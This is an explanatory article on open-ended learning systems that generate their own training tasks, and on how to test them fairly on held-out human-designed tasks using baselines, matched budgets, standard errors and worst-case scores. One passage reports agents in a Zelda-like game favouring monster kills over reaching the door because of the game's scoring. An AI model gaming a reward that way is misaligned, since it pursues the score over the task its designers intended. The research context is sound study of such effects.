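# Held-out human-designed tasks as a test of open-ended curricula

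## How systems that set their own tasks work, and why people test them on human tasks

In most machine learning, a person chooses the task, such as playing a board game, labelling photographs or solving programming problems. In open-ended learning, the algorithm produces the tasks as well. An open-ended system is meant to keep producing new tasks, skills or artifacts without a fixed end goal. A learner's curriculum is the sequence of tasks it trains on, and the curriculum is self-generated when the system proposes or selects those tasks.

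People build systems that set their own tasks because designing tasks by hand takes a lot of work, and because nobody knows in advance which simple skills a system must learn to reach a much harder one. Letting the system try many routes at once may work better. But if it is judged only on tasks it sets itself, it can keep succeeding indefinitely without learning anything useful. A common check is to test it on human-designed tasks that were kept out of its training.

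### POET, step by step

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) described an algorithm that a lot of later work builds on. A simulated robot, little more than a hull on two legs, has to walk from left to right across a two-dimensional obstacle course. A small neural network controls its hips and knees, using ten rangefinder readings and fourteen numbers about the body's position and movement. The robot earns points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting its hull or straining its motors, and loses 100 for falling over. To solve a course, it must reach the far end with a score of at least 230.

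Each course is a short list of numbers: stump height, gap width, the height and number of steps, and ground roughness. An algorithm can therefore edit a course as easily as a network. POET runs up to 20 courses at once, each with its own agent. It starts with one flat course and an untrained network, then repeats the following steps.

1. Mutate. POET makes new courses by randomly changing the numbers of old ones. A course may have children only if its agent already scores 200 on it, which roughly means that the agent reaches the end.
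2. Filter. Each child course gets a copy of its parent's agent. If that agent scores below 50, the course is too hard for now; above 300, it is too easy. POET throws out both sorts and ranks the rest by novelty, meaning the average distance between a course's numbers and those of its five nearest neighbours among all the courses admitted so far. The most novel get in first, and the oldest courses drop out to make room.
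3. Optimise. Every agent trains on its own course with evolution strategies (ES), a method that tries 512 random variations of the network's weights and shifts the weights towards the variations that scored well.
4. Transfer. At intervals POET tries the agents on one another's courses, both as they are and after a single step of training there. If a visitor beats the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

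Transfer is the unusual part of the method, and one episode shows its effect. The agent on the flat course had learned to shuffle along in a crouch, which works well enough on flat ground. At iteration 400, that course produced a child course with small stumps, and the crouching agent kept stumbling over them. Several hundred iterations later, the child course's agent had learned to stand up and jump, and at iteration 1,175 a copy of it moved back to the flat course. The upright gait eventually scored 349 there, against 309 for the crouch with the same amount of computation. When Wang and colleagues switched transfer off and trained the crouching agent alone for 3,000 iterations, little changed.

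So training on a course with stumps made a robot better at walking on ground without them. People in this field call such a task a stepping stone, and the hope of finding more of them is the main reason for letting a system set its own tasks. It is also hard to tell stepping stones from wasted effort, since the course with stumps would have seemed unhelpful for hundreds of iterations.

The loop also works on tasks other than robot walking. In *Transfer Dynamics in Emergent Evolutionary Curricula*, Dharna, Hoover and colleagues (2022) applied it to a Zelda-like video game, where the player must fetch a key and carry it to a door. Under the difficulty filter's new rules, a level was too easy if a player pressing buttons at random could win it, and too hard if a planning program could not. After sorting the levels into types, they found that transfers between types were rare but crucial to the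 system's success. They also found that the game's own scoring, which gives a point for each monster killed, produced agents that favoured killing monsters over reaching the door.

### Teachers, students and language models

POET creates new tasks by random mutation and then filters them. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) set out a framework, unsupervised environment design (UED), in which a teacher algorithm creates the tasks. A developer supplies an environment with some features left blank, such as a grid in which the positions of the walls, start and goal are open. The teacher fills in the blanks to produce a concrete environment, called a level. A student agent trains on that level, and the teacher then produces another. UED methods differ mainly in the teacher's objective.

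Domain randomisation draws levels at random, with no objective guiding the choice, and is the usual comparison for more sophisticated curricula. Randomly scattered blocks almost never form anything like a maze. A teacher designed to make the student fail can instead produce impossible levels, because the surest way to cause failure is to wall off the goal.

Choosing levels by regret steers the teacher away from impossible ones, such as a level whose goal is walled off. A student's regret on a level is the best achievable return minus the student's own return. On an impossible level the best achievable return is no better than the student's, so regret is zero and the teacher has no reason to choose it. Nobody knows the best achievable return without already having a perfect agent, so regret has to be estimated. Dennis and colleagues trained a second agent alongside the student and used the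 difference between the two agents' returns; later methods estimate regret from the student's own record. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) found in *No Regrets* that the popular estimates track the student's success rate instead of its regret, and that students were spending a good part of their training on levels they had already mastered.

Their replacement was learnability, defined as p(1−p), where p is the student's success rate on a level. The first factor is the chance that an attempt succeeds and so gives the student something to learn from. The second is the room left for improvement. Suppose that reaching the goal pays 1 and anything else pays 0, and that a perfect agent always solves a solvable level:

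| Level | Success rate p | Regret | Learnability p(1−p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nearly mastered | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Solved half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Rarely solved | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Solvable, never yet solved | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A teacher that maximises true regret sends this student to the level it has never solved, while one that maximises learnability sends it to the level it solves half the time. Learnability has become a popular criterion. For example, *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses it to select levels.

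In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) define learning progress as the recent change in an agent's probability of success on a task. They keep a fast and a slow running average of the success rate, reweight both to favour hard tasks, and take the gap between them. A gap in either direction counts, so the method also prioritises tasks the agent is forgetting. Without the reweighting, a rise in success rate from 0.3 to 0.5 is progress of 0.2. If the rate stays at 0.5 because the outcome is a coin flip, progress is zero, although learnability is at its maximum.

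All of these quantities measure how difficult a task is for a particular learner, regardless of what the task is for. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that rearranges silverware into slightly new configurations indefinitely, with something left to learn each time.

Language models can produce a much wider range of tasks because they can write a task as text or code instead of filling in a template. In *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), a language model reads descriptions of tasks that earlier agents learned or failed to learn, and proposes the next one in plain words, such as crossing a bridge with moving segments. A language model then turns the description into Python code that sets up the scene, advances the physics, gives the reward and ends the episode. If the code does not run, the system returns the error message to the model, up to five times. A model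 also judges whether the task is interesting compared with those already in the archive. If it is, a simulated robot trains on it, and another piece of generated code checks whether the robot succeeded. If the robot fails, the system revises the task, perhaps by simplifying the world or changing the reward.

Here the system sets the tasks, writes the checks for success and applies them. In a study with 50 participants, human judgements of whether the robot had completed the task agreed with the automatic checks only 72.7% of the time. Faldor and colleagues trained a separate agent for each task and did not test whether skills generalise from one task to another.

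The same approach is now used to train different kinds of learners. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes Eurekaverse, a system in which a language model proposes increasingly difficult parkour environments, and the skills learned there transfer to a real robot. In *Endless Terminals* (2026), the learner is a language model, and an automatic pipeline generates command-line tasks for it and tests for checking whether it has completed them.

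### How such a system measures its own progress

Builders of a system with no end goal need another way to tell whether it is still making progress. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) proposed counting the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved, or ANNECS. An environment counts if it meets two conditions. When it first appears, it must be neither too hard nor too easy, judged against every agent the run has produced so far, including retired ones. The system must also eventually solve it. The first condition tests for novelty by excluding environments that an old agent can already solve easily, while the second excludes impossible ones.

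ANNECS can detect stagnation. The original POET could vary only a handful of obstacle features, and its ANNECS score stopped rising after about 20,000 iterations. Enhanced POET generates terrain with small evolving networks that can in principle produce any ground shape, and its score rose almost linearly over 60,000 iterations, slowing slightly after 30,000. Other researchers have also adopted the measure. *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-Ended Learning* (2022), which modifies the agents in a POET-style system, treats ANNECS as its most important score.

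But both conditions refer only to the system's own agents and courses. *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (2022) illustrates the consequence with a process that only generates mazes. Each time the agent has some trouble with a new variation and eventually solves it, the count goes up by one. The count can keep rising for as long as there are new mazes, even if general capability doesn't grow. The same would be true if the tasks involved silverware instead of mazes. Faldor and colleagues made the related criticism that ANNECS doesn't measure how interesting a task is, and added a language model's judgment of interestingness as a third condition.

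Wang and colleagues tested the agents from one Enhanced POET run on all of its first 80 courses and found that the agents were specialists. They mostly failed on courses much newer than their own and had limited success even on older ones. This specialization plausibly makes the count easier to raise, because a course that a good all-round walker would find trivial can still be new to every agent in the population.

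Wang and colleagues anticipated that a sceptic might see POET as "a kind of meandering walk through problem space". They replied that its agents had learned "genuinely meaningful" skills, such as crossing ground that resembles old lava flows and bracing for landing after a long fall. The claim is reasonable for walking, where anyone can watch the video and recognise the skill. But it rests on the builders' own judgement, which is harder to make when the tasks are thousands of programs that nobody has read.

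### What the first evaluation of POET could show

In the 2019 paper, Wang and colleagues tested the narrower question of whether POET's undirected search was necessary to solve the courses it ended up solving. They picked courses that POET had created and solved, and tried other methods on them.

The simplest baseline was direct optimisation, which used the same ES algorithm to train agents from scratch on the finished course. On each of three courses, one with wide gaps, one with rough ground and one with high stumps, the best of five runs scored 39.6 or less, far below the 230 needed for success. The agents had learned to walk up to the first serious obstacle and stop there, because falling carries a penalty of 100 points and standing still carries almost none.

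The stronger baseline was a direct-path curriculum. It started on flat ground and gradually raised the obstacle settings towards the target, moving on each time the agent scored well enough. Each attempt got as many ES steps as POET had used along the line of ancestors leading to that target. It often solved the easiest targets but failed on the harder ones. POET without its transfer step solved none of the courses in the hardest category. The 2020 paper repeated the comparison on Enhanced POET's courses and added a second standard training algorithm, PPO. The results were similar, with the baselines handling courses from early in a run but doing significantly worse on later ones.

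The optimiser fails when it trains on a course from scratch or along a straight path, but succeeds when it can draw on many branches and swap agents between them. This is decent evidence that the stepping stones mattered.

Two features of the design favour POET. First, the targets were courses that POET had already solved, so its own success rate was 100% by construction. Wang and colleagues explain that there is little else to compare when an algorithm has no preconceived target, and they acknowledge that POET cannot guarantee reaching any particular target. Second, the budget counts only the line of ancestors that led to the target and omits the computation POET used on other branches. That is fair for measuring how hard the target is to reach, but measuring how much exploration was wasted would require counting those branches too.

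The experiments showed that the courses POET generated were hard, but no result on those courses, however lopsided, could show that they were worth solving. Wang and colleagues had a human-designed course available, the "Hardcore" version of the walking environment they had adapted. They compared its settings with POET's to show that POET's gaps were at least twice as wide and its hardest ground at least 4.5 times as rough, but they did not report testing POET's agents on the Hardcore course.

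### The held-out human task

Dennis and colleagues pointed out that the POET papers had not investigated whether generating environments helps agents in new ones. They therefore ended their own experiments by testing agents on levels that the teacher had no part in making, including a labyrinth and a maze that a person had designed to be difficult.

Such a level is a held-out task: it serves only for testing, never for training or for choosing between versions of the system. The second half of that definition is easy to break by accident, since a researcher who tries ten settings and keeps the one with the best test score has in effect trained on the test. Dennis and colleagues chose their settings on a separate set of validation levels. What they then measured was zero-shot transfer, the agent's performance on a held-out task with no further training on it. (POET's transfer step is a different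 thing, in which agents move between the system's own courses and go on training there.)

A system can do well on the tasks it generates and still do badly on tasks designed by people. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) reported such a case. Its agents trained on automatically generated levels of several video games and were then tested on five human-designed levels of each. In Frogs, they could not win any of these five levels, but in Solarfox, one group did about as well on the human-designed levels as on generated ones.

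Testing on hand-designed levels has since become the standard way to evaluate UED, as Rutherford and colleagues note, though they object that the levels are arbitrary. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) still uses zero-shot performance on hand-designed levels as its main measure. For its standard grid world, it reuses eight mazes from earlier work, which is a small set for judging a method.

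## Stating the claim and choosing the comparisons

Suppose an agent spends a month training on mazes it generated for itself, and then solves 60% of a set of mazes that people drew by hand. Someone could draw any of three conclusions from this:

1. Capability: the agent can do tasks that people care about.
2. Cause: it can do them because of the curriculum it generated.
3. Relevance: most of that curriculum helped.

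It is easy to run these together, but they need different evidence.

A claim about capability needs a score on held-out tasks and some idea of what a good score would be. Random actions often score above zero. Reveron-Fonseca (2026) found in *Memory or a Clock?* that they succeeded on 14.1% of the test maps in a small grid world where an agent has to pick up a red ball. The best possible score can also be below 100%. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) compared fourteen curricula on five simulated four-legged robots. A robot succeeded if it stayed upright and ended far enough from where it started. The test commands include turning, so even if the robots followed them perfectly, Spot would get far enough on only about 62% of levels and Barkour on 95%. A score of 60% is therefore close to the maximum for Spot but well below it for Barkour.

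To show that the curriculum caused the result, a researcher has to train a second agent in the same way on different tasks and see how much worse it does. Without that comparison, the researcher can't rule out that the 60% came from the network, the learning algorithm or the amount of practice.

Relevance is much harder to show. If a tenth of the mazes taught the agent everything the test requires and the rest taught it nothing, the score could still be 60%. Beating an agent trained on random mazes doesn't establish relevance either, because random mazes may be even more wasteful. The direct evidence comes from removing part of the curriculum, training new agents on what remains, and checking whether the held-out score falls. Judging the tasks by eye is less reliable, since some that look silly may be stepping stones, like POET's stumps. Removal can also mislead, because if two groups of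 mazes teach the same skill, deleting either one changes nothing and both look irrelevant. The smallest share of waste this method can detect depends on how noisy the scores are.

### Transfer gain and what to compare with

The transfer gain puts a number on the causal claim. It is the mean, over the held-out tasks, of the score after self-generated training minus the score after a comparison training of equal budget:

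G = (1/M) × Σᵢ (Sᵢ − Cᵢ)

Here M is the number of held-out tasks, Sᵢ is the score on task i after self-generated training, and Cᵢ is the score on the same task after the comparison training. Each score is an average over several independent training runs.

Because G is an average, it can hide gains and losses on individual tasks. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) had AI coding agents try to improve a small language model in five domains. With one agent, the model's final coding score rose from 65.0 to 70.5 while its mathematics score fell from 65.3 to 58.7. The average over all five domains fell by only about 0.7 points. The per-task differences should therefore appear next to the mean.

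The meaning of G also depends on the comparison:

| Comparison | What a positive gain shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained or base model | Training helped | Whether other training would have helped as much |
| Random tasks from the same space | Choosing the tasks helped | Whether the choice only made them easier |
| Random easy tasks | The choice did more than lower the difficulty | Whether people could have chosen better |
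| Human-made training tasks | The system beat a human-designed curriculum | Whether the designers had tried hard |
| The target tasks themselves | The indirect route beat the direct one | Whether better direct training exists |

The untrained model is the only baseline that can't be matched on training budget, since its budget is zero. It is still worth including, because if the trained model scores lower, that shows the self-generated curriculum made it worse.

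Changing the comparison can turn a method's gain into a loss. One method that Gilewicz and colleagues tested, ACCEL, stores levels with high estimated regret and makes small edits to them. On a simulated Go1 robot, it solved 45.1% of the held-out terrain. Domain randomisation solved 30.2%, so ACCEL gained 14.9 points over it, although mixing easier levels into the random ones recovered most of that difference. Legged-robot researchers also have a standard curriculum that makes the ground harder as the robots succeed and easier when they barely move. An adapted version of it solved 45.8%, so ACCEL's gain over that curriculum was −0.7 points. A paper that reported only the 14.9-point gain would be accurate but would mislead most readers.

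In systems such as OMNI-EPIC, a language model writes each task as code. A program drawn at random would almost never run, so "random tasks" needs a definition. One reasonable control has the same model write tasks without the archive or the judgement of interestingness. The gain over this control measures the effect of task selection, excluding whatever the model learned from human writing about which tasks are worth doing, because both agents benefit from that.

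An agent trained directly on the target tasks would normally outperform one trained on an open-ended curriculum, and the gap is then the performance lost by not knowing the target in advance. POET's courses are an exception, because direct optimisation failed on them. The directly trained agent could also do better by memorising the target tasks, so a fair comparison trains it on some instances and tests both agents on new ones of the same kind.

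Whichever comparison a researcher picks, the two agents should differ only in their tasks. Reveron-Fonseca shows how other differences can exaggerate an effect, in this case the benefit of memory. An agent with memory beat one without it by 25 percentage points, but it also had a larger network and could track how much time had passed. A memoryless agent of the same size came within 3.3 points when given the current time step as an input. An open-ended system can easily differ from its baseline in similar ways, such as a larger network or more careful tuning.

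The methods being compared have to use the same rule for choosing which version of the agent to test. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, describe an Atari algorithm whose published score was the best of ten evaluations during training. When they applied the same rule to an older algorithm, it scored far higher than the newer one's published result.

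### Matching the budgets

Running a teacher takes computation. It may try out thousands of levels to see how hard they are, train a second agent to estimate regret, or call a language model to write tasks that turn out not to run. A comparison can defensibly give both students the same amount of training, which tests whether the tasks are better, or give both whole systems the same total computation, which tests whether the method is worth using.

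Gilewicz and colleagues gave every method the same number of simulated steps, a billion for most robots, and included the steps used to score levels. ACCEL's student on Go1 therefore trained for only 786 million of its billion steps. This is the right way to count steps for deciding whether to use ACCEL, and it makes ACCEL's lead over domain randomisation more impressive.

They made an exception for PAIRED, the method of Dennis and colleagues that trains a second agent to estimate regret, by not counting the second agent's steps. PAIRED and its variants therefore simulated twice as many steps as the others and took 1.8 to 1.9 times as long. This hardly matters on most of the robots, because plain PAIRED did badly even with the extra simulation. On Spot, however, a PAIRED variant led with 23.2% of the held-out terrain, against 17.1% for ACCEL, and the extra simulation could be part of the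 reason.

A simple fix is to add up everything the open-ended system used, including discarded tasks and helper agents, and give the comparison agent the same total for ordinary training. If one system also calls a large language model, the total has to be measured in processor time or money, because simulated steps don't include those calls. If the generated tasks will train many later agents, it is fair to divide the total for making them among those agents, provided that the report also gives the full amount.

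It also helps to publish the whole learning curve. In the quadruped benchmark, nearly every method on one robot, W01-TEK, levelled off in about the first 100 million steps of a 300-million-step run, so a modest mismatch in training budget would change little. On Go1 and Barkour, the curves were still rising at a billion steps, so the rankings there may not hold for a larger budget.

### Zero-shot testing or fine-tuning first

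Zero-shot testing is the fairer measure if people will use the agent without further training, or if each attempt at the real task takes a lot of time or money. It is also harder to manipulate, because nobody can adjust anything after seeing the task.

A zero-shot test can miss useful learning. An agent that has explored a room full of objects without a goal may have learned much about how they move, yet score nothing on a test of hitting the yellow ball because it has no information that the yellow ball is the target. If the agent is meant to be a starting point for further training, the better measure is its score after a fixed amount of fine-tuning, meaning additional training on the target task. In *Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024), a pretrained agent that could not solve certain hard levels zero-shot learned to solve them with fine-tuning, while an agent trained from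 scratch never solved them consistently.

*OPEn* (Gan, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment of this sort. A rolling robot explored a simulated tabletop for up to 2 million interactions without a task or reward, then received 1 million interactions of rewarded training on each of four test tasks. An agent that skipped the exploration got the same rewarded training. On a score that combines success with speed, the best explorer reached 0.532 at finding a target, against 0.509 for the agent that started from scratch and 0.584 for people. On a task that required using a ramp as a tool, the scores were 0.125, 0.113 and 0.363, in the same order. An agent whose early experience came from random actions did far worse than the one that started from scratch, scoring 0.149 on the target task.

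Curiosity was much better than random exploration and slightly better than no exploration. The second comparison favors the explorer, which had up to three times as much total experience as the agent starting from scratch. That is fair if exploration is easy to provide and rewarded practice is scarce. Otherwise the agent starting from scratch should have had the extra 2 million interactions too.

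The measured gain depends on the amount of fine-tuning. With very little, the test is nearly zero-shot. With a huge amount, an agent can learn an easy task from any starting point, so the gain shrinks towards zero. Reporting the gain for several amounts of fine-tuning avoids having to pick one. Because fine-tuning trains the agent on the task, the final test needs new instances of it. Gan and colleagues tested on 100 randomly generated puzzles per task.

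### The standard error of a transfer gain

Two agents trained identically except for their random seeds can end up with quite different scores. *Phantom Gains* (2026) compared three runs of a method that trains a language model on its own majority-vote answers, using the same 175 test problems each time. Judged by the first run alone, the method improved the model, which gained 20 problems and lost 11. In the other two runs the model got worse, gaining 19 and 18 problems but losing 29 and 24.

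The standard error of a transfer gain is the typical distance between the measured gain and the true one. It has two sources. The runs might have gone differently, and the suite might have contained different tasks. If the runs and tasks are independent, the variances add up:

SE² = σ_S²/n_S + σ_C²/n_C + σ_D²/M

Here σ_S and σ_C are the run-to-run standard deviations of the average score under self-generated and comparison training, n_S and n_C are the numbers of runs, and σ_D is the standard deviation of the per-task differences across the M tasks.

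Suppose two methods have 5 runs each, with a run-to-run standard deviation of 4 points, and the differences between them across 50 tasks have a standard deviation of 15 points. The runs contribute 16/5 + 16/5 = 6.4 to the variance of the measured gain, and the tasks contribute 225/50 = 4.5. The total is 10.9, so the standard error is 3.3 points. A measured gain of 5 points would have a 95% interval of roughly −1.5 to 11.5, so the true gain could easily be zero. With so few runs, the correct interval is a bit wider. Quadrupling the runs would reduce the standard error to 2.5 points, and quadrupling the tasks would reduce it to 2.7.

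Adding more tasks does not reduce the 6.4. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) points out that the randomness of a training run affects all the questions together, so it does not average out over them. The standard deviation used must be the one between independent runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns against using the variation between checkpoints of a single run or the spread of scores within one test.

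In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues found that deep reinforcement learning studies usually used 3 to 10 runs, and that many published improvements disappeared once they accounted for the uncertainty. They recommended reporting confidence intervals computed by resampling the runs, and using the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarter of scores so that a few extreme ones don't dominate. Their advice on intervals still holds, but for transfer gains the interquartile mean should come second to the plain mean, because the extreme tasks may be where the curriculum made a difference.

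*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, found that the half-width of a 95% interval fell from about 90% of the mean score with 2 runs to 40% with 3 and 22% with 5. On two of its tasks, three runs agreed closely by chance, giving a narrow interval that the next 17 contradicted. *What Broke & Why* calculates that, at its measured variability, supporting a claimed gain of 5 points takes 16 runs per method, and a gain of 2 points takes about a hundred. With the 4-point standard deviation used above, an 80% chance of detecting the gain on a fixed suite would take 11 runs per method for 5 points and 63 for 2.

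The choice of score also affects how many runs are needed. Reveron-Fonseca found that about ten pairs of runs were enough to detect a 10-point gap in success rate. Detecting the same gap in a yes-or-no verdict on whether each agent had "acquired" the task would take about a hundred, because 76% of the variation in that verdict was noise from the test episodes. Repeating the test on the finished agents reduces this kind of noise without new training.

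Whether to include the 4.5 for tasks depends on the claim. If the claim is that one curriculum beat another on these 50 tasks, the tasks are fixed and the differences between them are part of the result. The standard error is then √6.4, or 2.5 points, without the 4.5. If the claim is that the curriculum helps on tasks of this kind, the 50 tasks are a sample. Another 50 would have given a different average, so the 4.5 should be included. When Agarwal and colleagues resampled the Atari games as well as the runs, the intervals became much wider.

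People who ask whether self-generated training is useful almost never care about 50 particular mazes, so they should usually include the task term in the standard error. The resulting error bar is probably still too optimistic. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as random draws from a much larger imagined population, but nobody picks hand-made tasks at random, and a standard error doesn't account for bias in how they were picked.

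Held-out tasks also tend to come in families. Miller shows that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage. The quadruped suite has 1,792 held-out levels, but they come from seven kinds of terrain, so the sample size for a claim about new kinds of terrain is closer to seven. If the 50 tasks in the example were ten families of five near-copies, the task term would rise from 4.5 to 22.5, and the standard error would rise from 3.3 points to 5.4.

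## Choosing the held-out tasks, and how the choice biases the result

A standard error doesn't show whether the held-out tasks are the right kind. A researcher can measure an agent's success on mazes very precisely and still know nothing about whether the agent can tidy a room.

Researchers can test a self-generated curriculum on new tasks they write themselves, tasks from an existing benchmark, or levels sampled at random from the generator's own space. Random levels are the main alternative to human-designed tasks, and several recent papers report results on both.

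| Source of tasks | Population it represents | Inside the space the generator can reach? |
|---|---|---|
| Written for the test | What its authors think an agent should handle | Often mostly inside, because the authors use the same simulator |
| Borrowed from a benchmark | What other people wanted to measure, perhaps for another purpose | Sometimes; the tasks may need features the generator lacks |
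| Sampled at random | The generator's settings, in the proportions the sampler draws them | Always |

A task lies inside the generator's space if some setting of the generator would produce it. If an agent fails such a task, the curriculum could have included it and perhaps should have. If the failed task lies outside the space, the generator may have been unable to produce anything similar, and a better choice of levels might not have helped. A single average over all the tasks doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of failure.

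Tasks inside the space can still be hard. Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, trained agents to follow instructions such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square" in small grid worlds, and wrote 150 problems to test them. All but 6 use the same kind of room layout as the training levels. The difficulty comes from where the objects are and what the instructions leave out. In one problem, the agent has to face a square, but unlocking the door to the nearest one makes the problem unsolvable. A random generator could produce that trap, but probably not often.

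Borrowed tasks can't have been designed to favour the system under test, because their designers had never heard of it. Rutherford and colleagues built JaxNav, a simulator for wheeled robots in which the gaps between robot and obstacles are about as tight as on the test maps of the BARN Challenge, an annual robot-navigation competition. Those maps would be a natural borrowed test for agents trained in JaxNav. For language models, borrowed tasks carry a risk of contamination, because they may already be in the training data.

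### The case for random levels

Rutherford and colleagues made two objections to hand-made levels. The levels are arbitrary, so a score on them isn't representative of general performance. They also don't test a central claim of UED, that it produces agents that cope with even the worst solvable levels in the space. Someone drawing mazes has no particular way to find the ones a given agent will fail.

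Their alternative finds those levels by brute force:

1. Sample 10,000 random levels, all of them solvable, meaning that the agent can reach the goal.
2. Run the trained agent for 10 episodes on each level.
3. Find the α per cent of levels with the lowest success rates.
4. Run the agent again on those levels and average the new success rates.

The result is the conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α. Rutherford and colleagues calculate it for every training run and for a range of α. At α = 100, it is the mean success rate.

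Step 4 is necessary because the episodes that pick out the worst levels give too low a score for them. Gilewicz and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that solves every level exactly half the time, so that no level is really worse than another and the true CVaR is 0.5. With 4 episodes per level, chance alone leaves 1/16 of the levels with no successes and 4/16 with one. The "worst" quarter then consists of all the levels with no successes, plus enough levels with one success (3/16 of the total) to make up the quarter:

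(1/16 × 0 + 3/16 × 0.25) ÷ 4/16 = 0.1875

The worst quarter therefore scores 0.19 instead of 0.5. More episodes would help, but by the same arithmetic, 10 per level would still give only 0.30 for the worst quarter and 0.09 for the worst 1%.

Scoring the levels on fresh episodes fixes the problem. Gilewicz and colleagues run two passes of four episodes, rank the levels on one pass and score them on the other, then swap the passes and average the results. In their simulation, this cross-fitted estimate was 0.49. It can err slightly in the other direction when levels do differ in difficulty, because a noisy ranking misses some of the levels where the agent is truly worst.

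The worst-case test can reveal differences between methods that don't show up on hand-made levels. On Minigrid, the standard maze environment, Rutherford and colleagues found that most methods did about equally well on the hand-made levels, but their own method, Sampling For Learnability (SFL), was clearly ahead on the worst-case levels. In JaxNav with a single robot, all the methods had similar mean success rates, but SFL did better on the levels where each agent was weakest.

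They also count how many levels one method solves more often than another, because methods with equal means can differ on individual levels.

### What random levels leave out

A randomly generated level may not matter to anyone. Rutherford and colleagues grant that hand-designed levels show how agents perform on human-relevant tasks. This is a decisive reason to use hand-designed levels if the aim is to detect irrelevant exploration. For example, if a generator only rearranges silverware, an agent could score 100% even on the levels where it does worst without learning anything useful.

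Random levels are arbitrary too, because someone has to choose the sampler. When Rutherford and colleagues repeated the Minigrid test with at most 30 walls per maze instead of 60, the methods performed very similarly. Allowing more complicated mazes is a sensible reason to use 60 walls, but the designer is still judging which mazes matter.

Another limitation is that levels must be solvable. In a maze, a simple path search can check this. In the grid worlds of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, an instruction may call for a door that doesn't exist or a key that the agent can't reach, and they point out that guaranteeing solvability may require solving the problem. When they drew instructions and rooms independently, only 2.7% of the combinations were solvable. With a sampler like that and no filter, the worst quarter would be almost entirely impossible problems, and every method would score about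 zero.

A random test can also be almost the same as the training. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) mention in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* that in Craftax, a survival game, domain randomisation trains on the same distribution of levels that the evaluation uses. A good score there means the agent has learned the game it practised, though the particular test levels may be new.

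The worst-case test is therefore a good measure of reliability within the generator's space, but human-designed tasks are needed to find out whether that space contains anything useful. Monette and colleagues ran both kinds of test. The choice made little difference in Craftax and another grid world, XLand-Minigrid, where the worst-case results roughly matched the main ones, but it made a large difference for walking robots.

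### Fourteen curricula on two kinds of terrain

The benchmark by Gilewicz and colleagues, published in October 2026, is the most detailed comparison of the two kinds of test. Each of its fourteen curricula ran on all five robots with five random seeds, for a total of 350 runs. Each training level has eight parameters, including slope, stair height, gap width and block size.

For the random test, the researchers drew 2,048 levels from this space and shrank their features to a quarter of full size because full-size levels were too hard. The best curriculum solved 19% of the full-size levels on the Go1 robot, and no curriculum solved more than 5% on Go2, Barkour or Spot.

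The held-out suite has seven families of terrain: stairs up, stairs down, slopes up, slopes down, trenches, waves and random blocks. Each comes in four strengths with 64 instances per strength, and the score is the mean over the 28 combinations. Each held-out level contains one kind of obstacle, unlike a random level, which mixes several. Seven of the 28 combinations also fall outside the training ranges. Stairs up reach 8 cm, for example, against a maximum of 5 cm in training, and three of the four trench widths exceed the widest training gap.

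These are the success rates on two of the robots, in per cent:

| Curriculum | Go1, random | Go1, held-out | Barkour, random | Barkour, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR: random levels at full difficulty | 34.9 | 30.2 | 20.9 | 22.3 |
| DR-easy: random levels at a tenth of full difficulty | 61.6 | 38.6 | 59.5 | 28.3 |
| DR-mixed: random levels at random difficulty | 61.2 | 42.5 | 36.4 | 34.2 |
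| Terrain-CL: harder after success, easier after failure | 62.3 | 45.8 | 60.1 | 42.8 |
| ACCEL: edits levels with high estimated regret | 53.7 | 45.1 | 54.7 | 38.3 |
| ACCEL-LP: ACCEL, but choosing by learning progress | 64.0 | 40.4 | 59.0 | 30.1 |
| SFL: replays random levels with high learnability | 45.1 | 40.5 | 31.1 | 45.2 |

On three of the five robots, the method that did best on random levels did not do best on held-out terrain. On Go1, ACCEL-LP did best on random levels and Terrain-CL did best on held-out terrain. The best methods on the two tests were Terrain-CL and ACCEL, respectively, on Go2, and Terrain-CL and SFL on Barkour. On the other two robots, W01-TEK and Spot, the same method did best on both tests.

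When the leading method changes between test sets, the change can be partly due to chance. ACCEL-LP's lead over Terrain-CL on Go1's random levels is only 1.7 points, which is too small to distinguish from a tie with five seeds. But some of the reversals are much too large to be chance. On Barkour, ACCEL-LP beats SFL by 27.9 points on random levels and loses to it by 15.1 on held-out terrain, while the standard deviations across seeds are 4 points or less.

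Many curricula begin with easy levels, so they might beat domain randomisation merely because their levels are easier. DR-easy and DR-mixed control for this by using easier levels without selecting individual ones. On Go1's random levels, DR-easy scores 61.6% and Terrain-CL 62.3%, which suggests that adapting the difficulty to the robot achieves nothing. On held-out terrain, the same agents score 38.6% and 45.8%, so adapting the difficulty seems to add about 7 points. The choice of test therefore affects whether the benefit seems to come from the curriculum or just the easy start.

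Which control does better also depends on the test. DR-easy is 23 points ahead of DR-mixed on Barkour's random levels but 6 points behind on the held-out terrain. DR-mixed recovers 58% of Terrain-CL's held-out advantage over plain domain randomisation on Barkour and 79% on Go1. A paper that used only DR-easy as its control would overstate the value of the adaptive curriculum.

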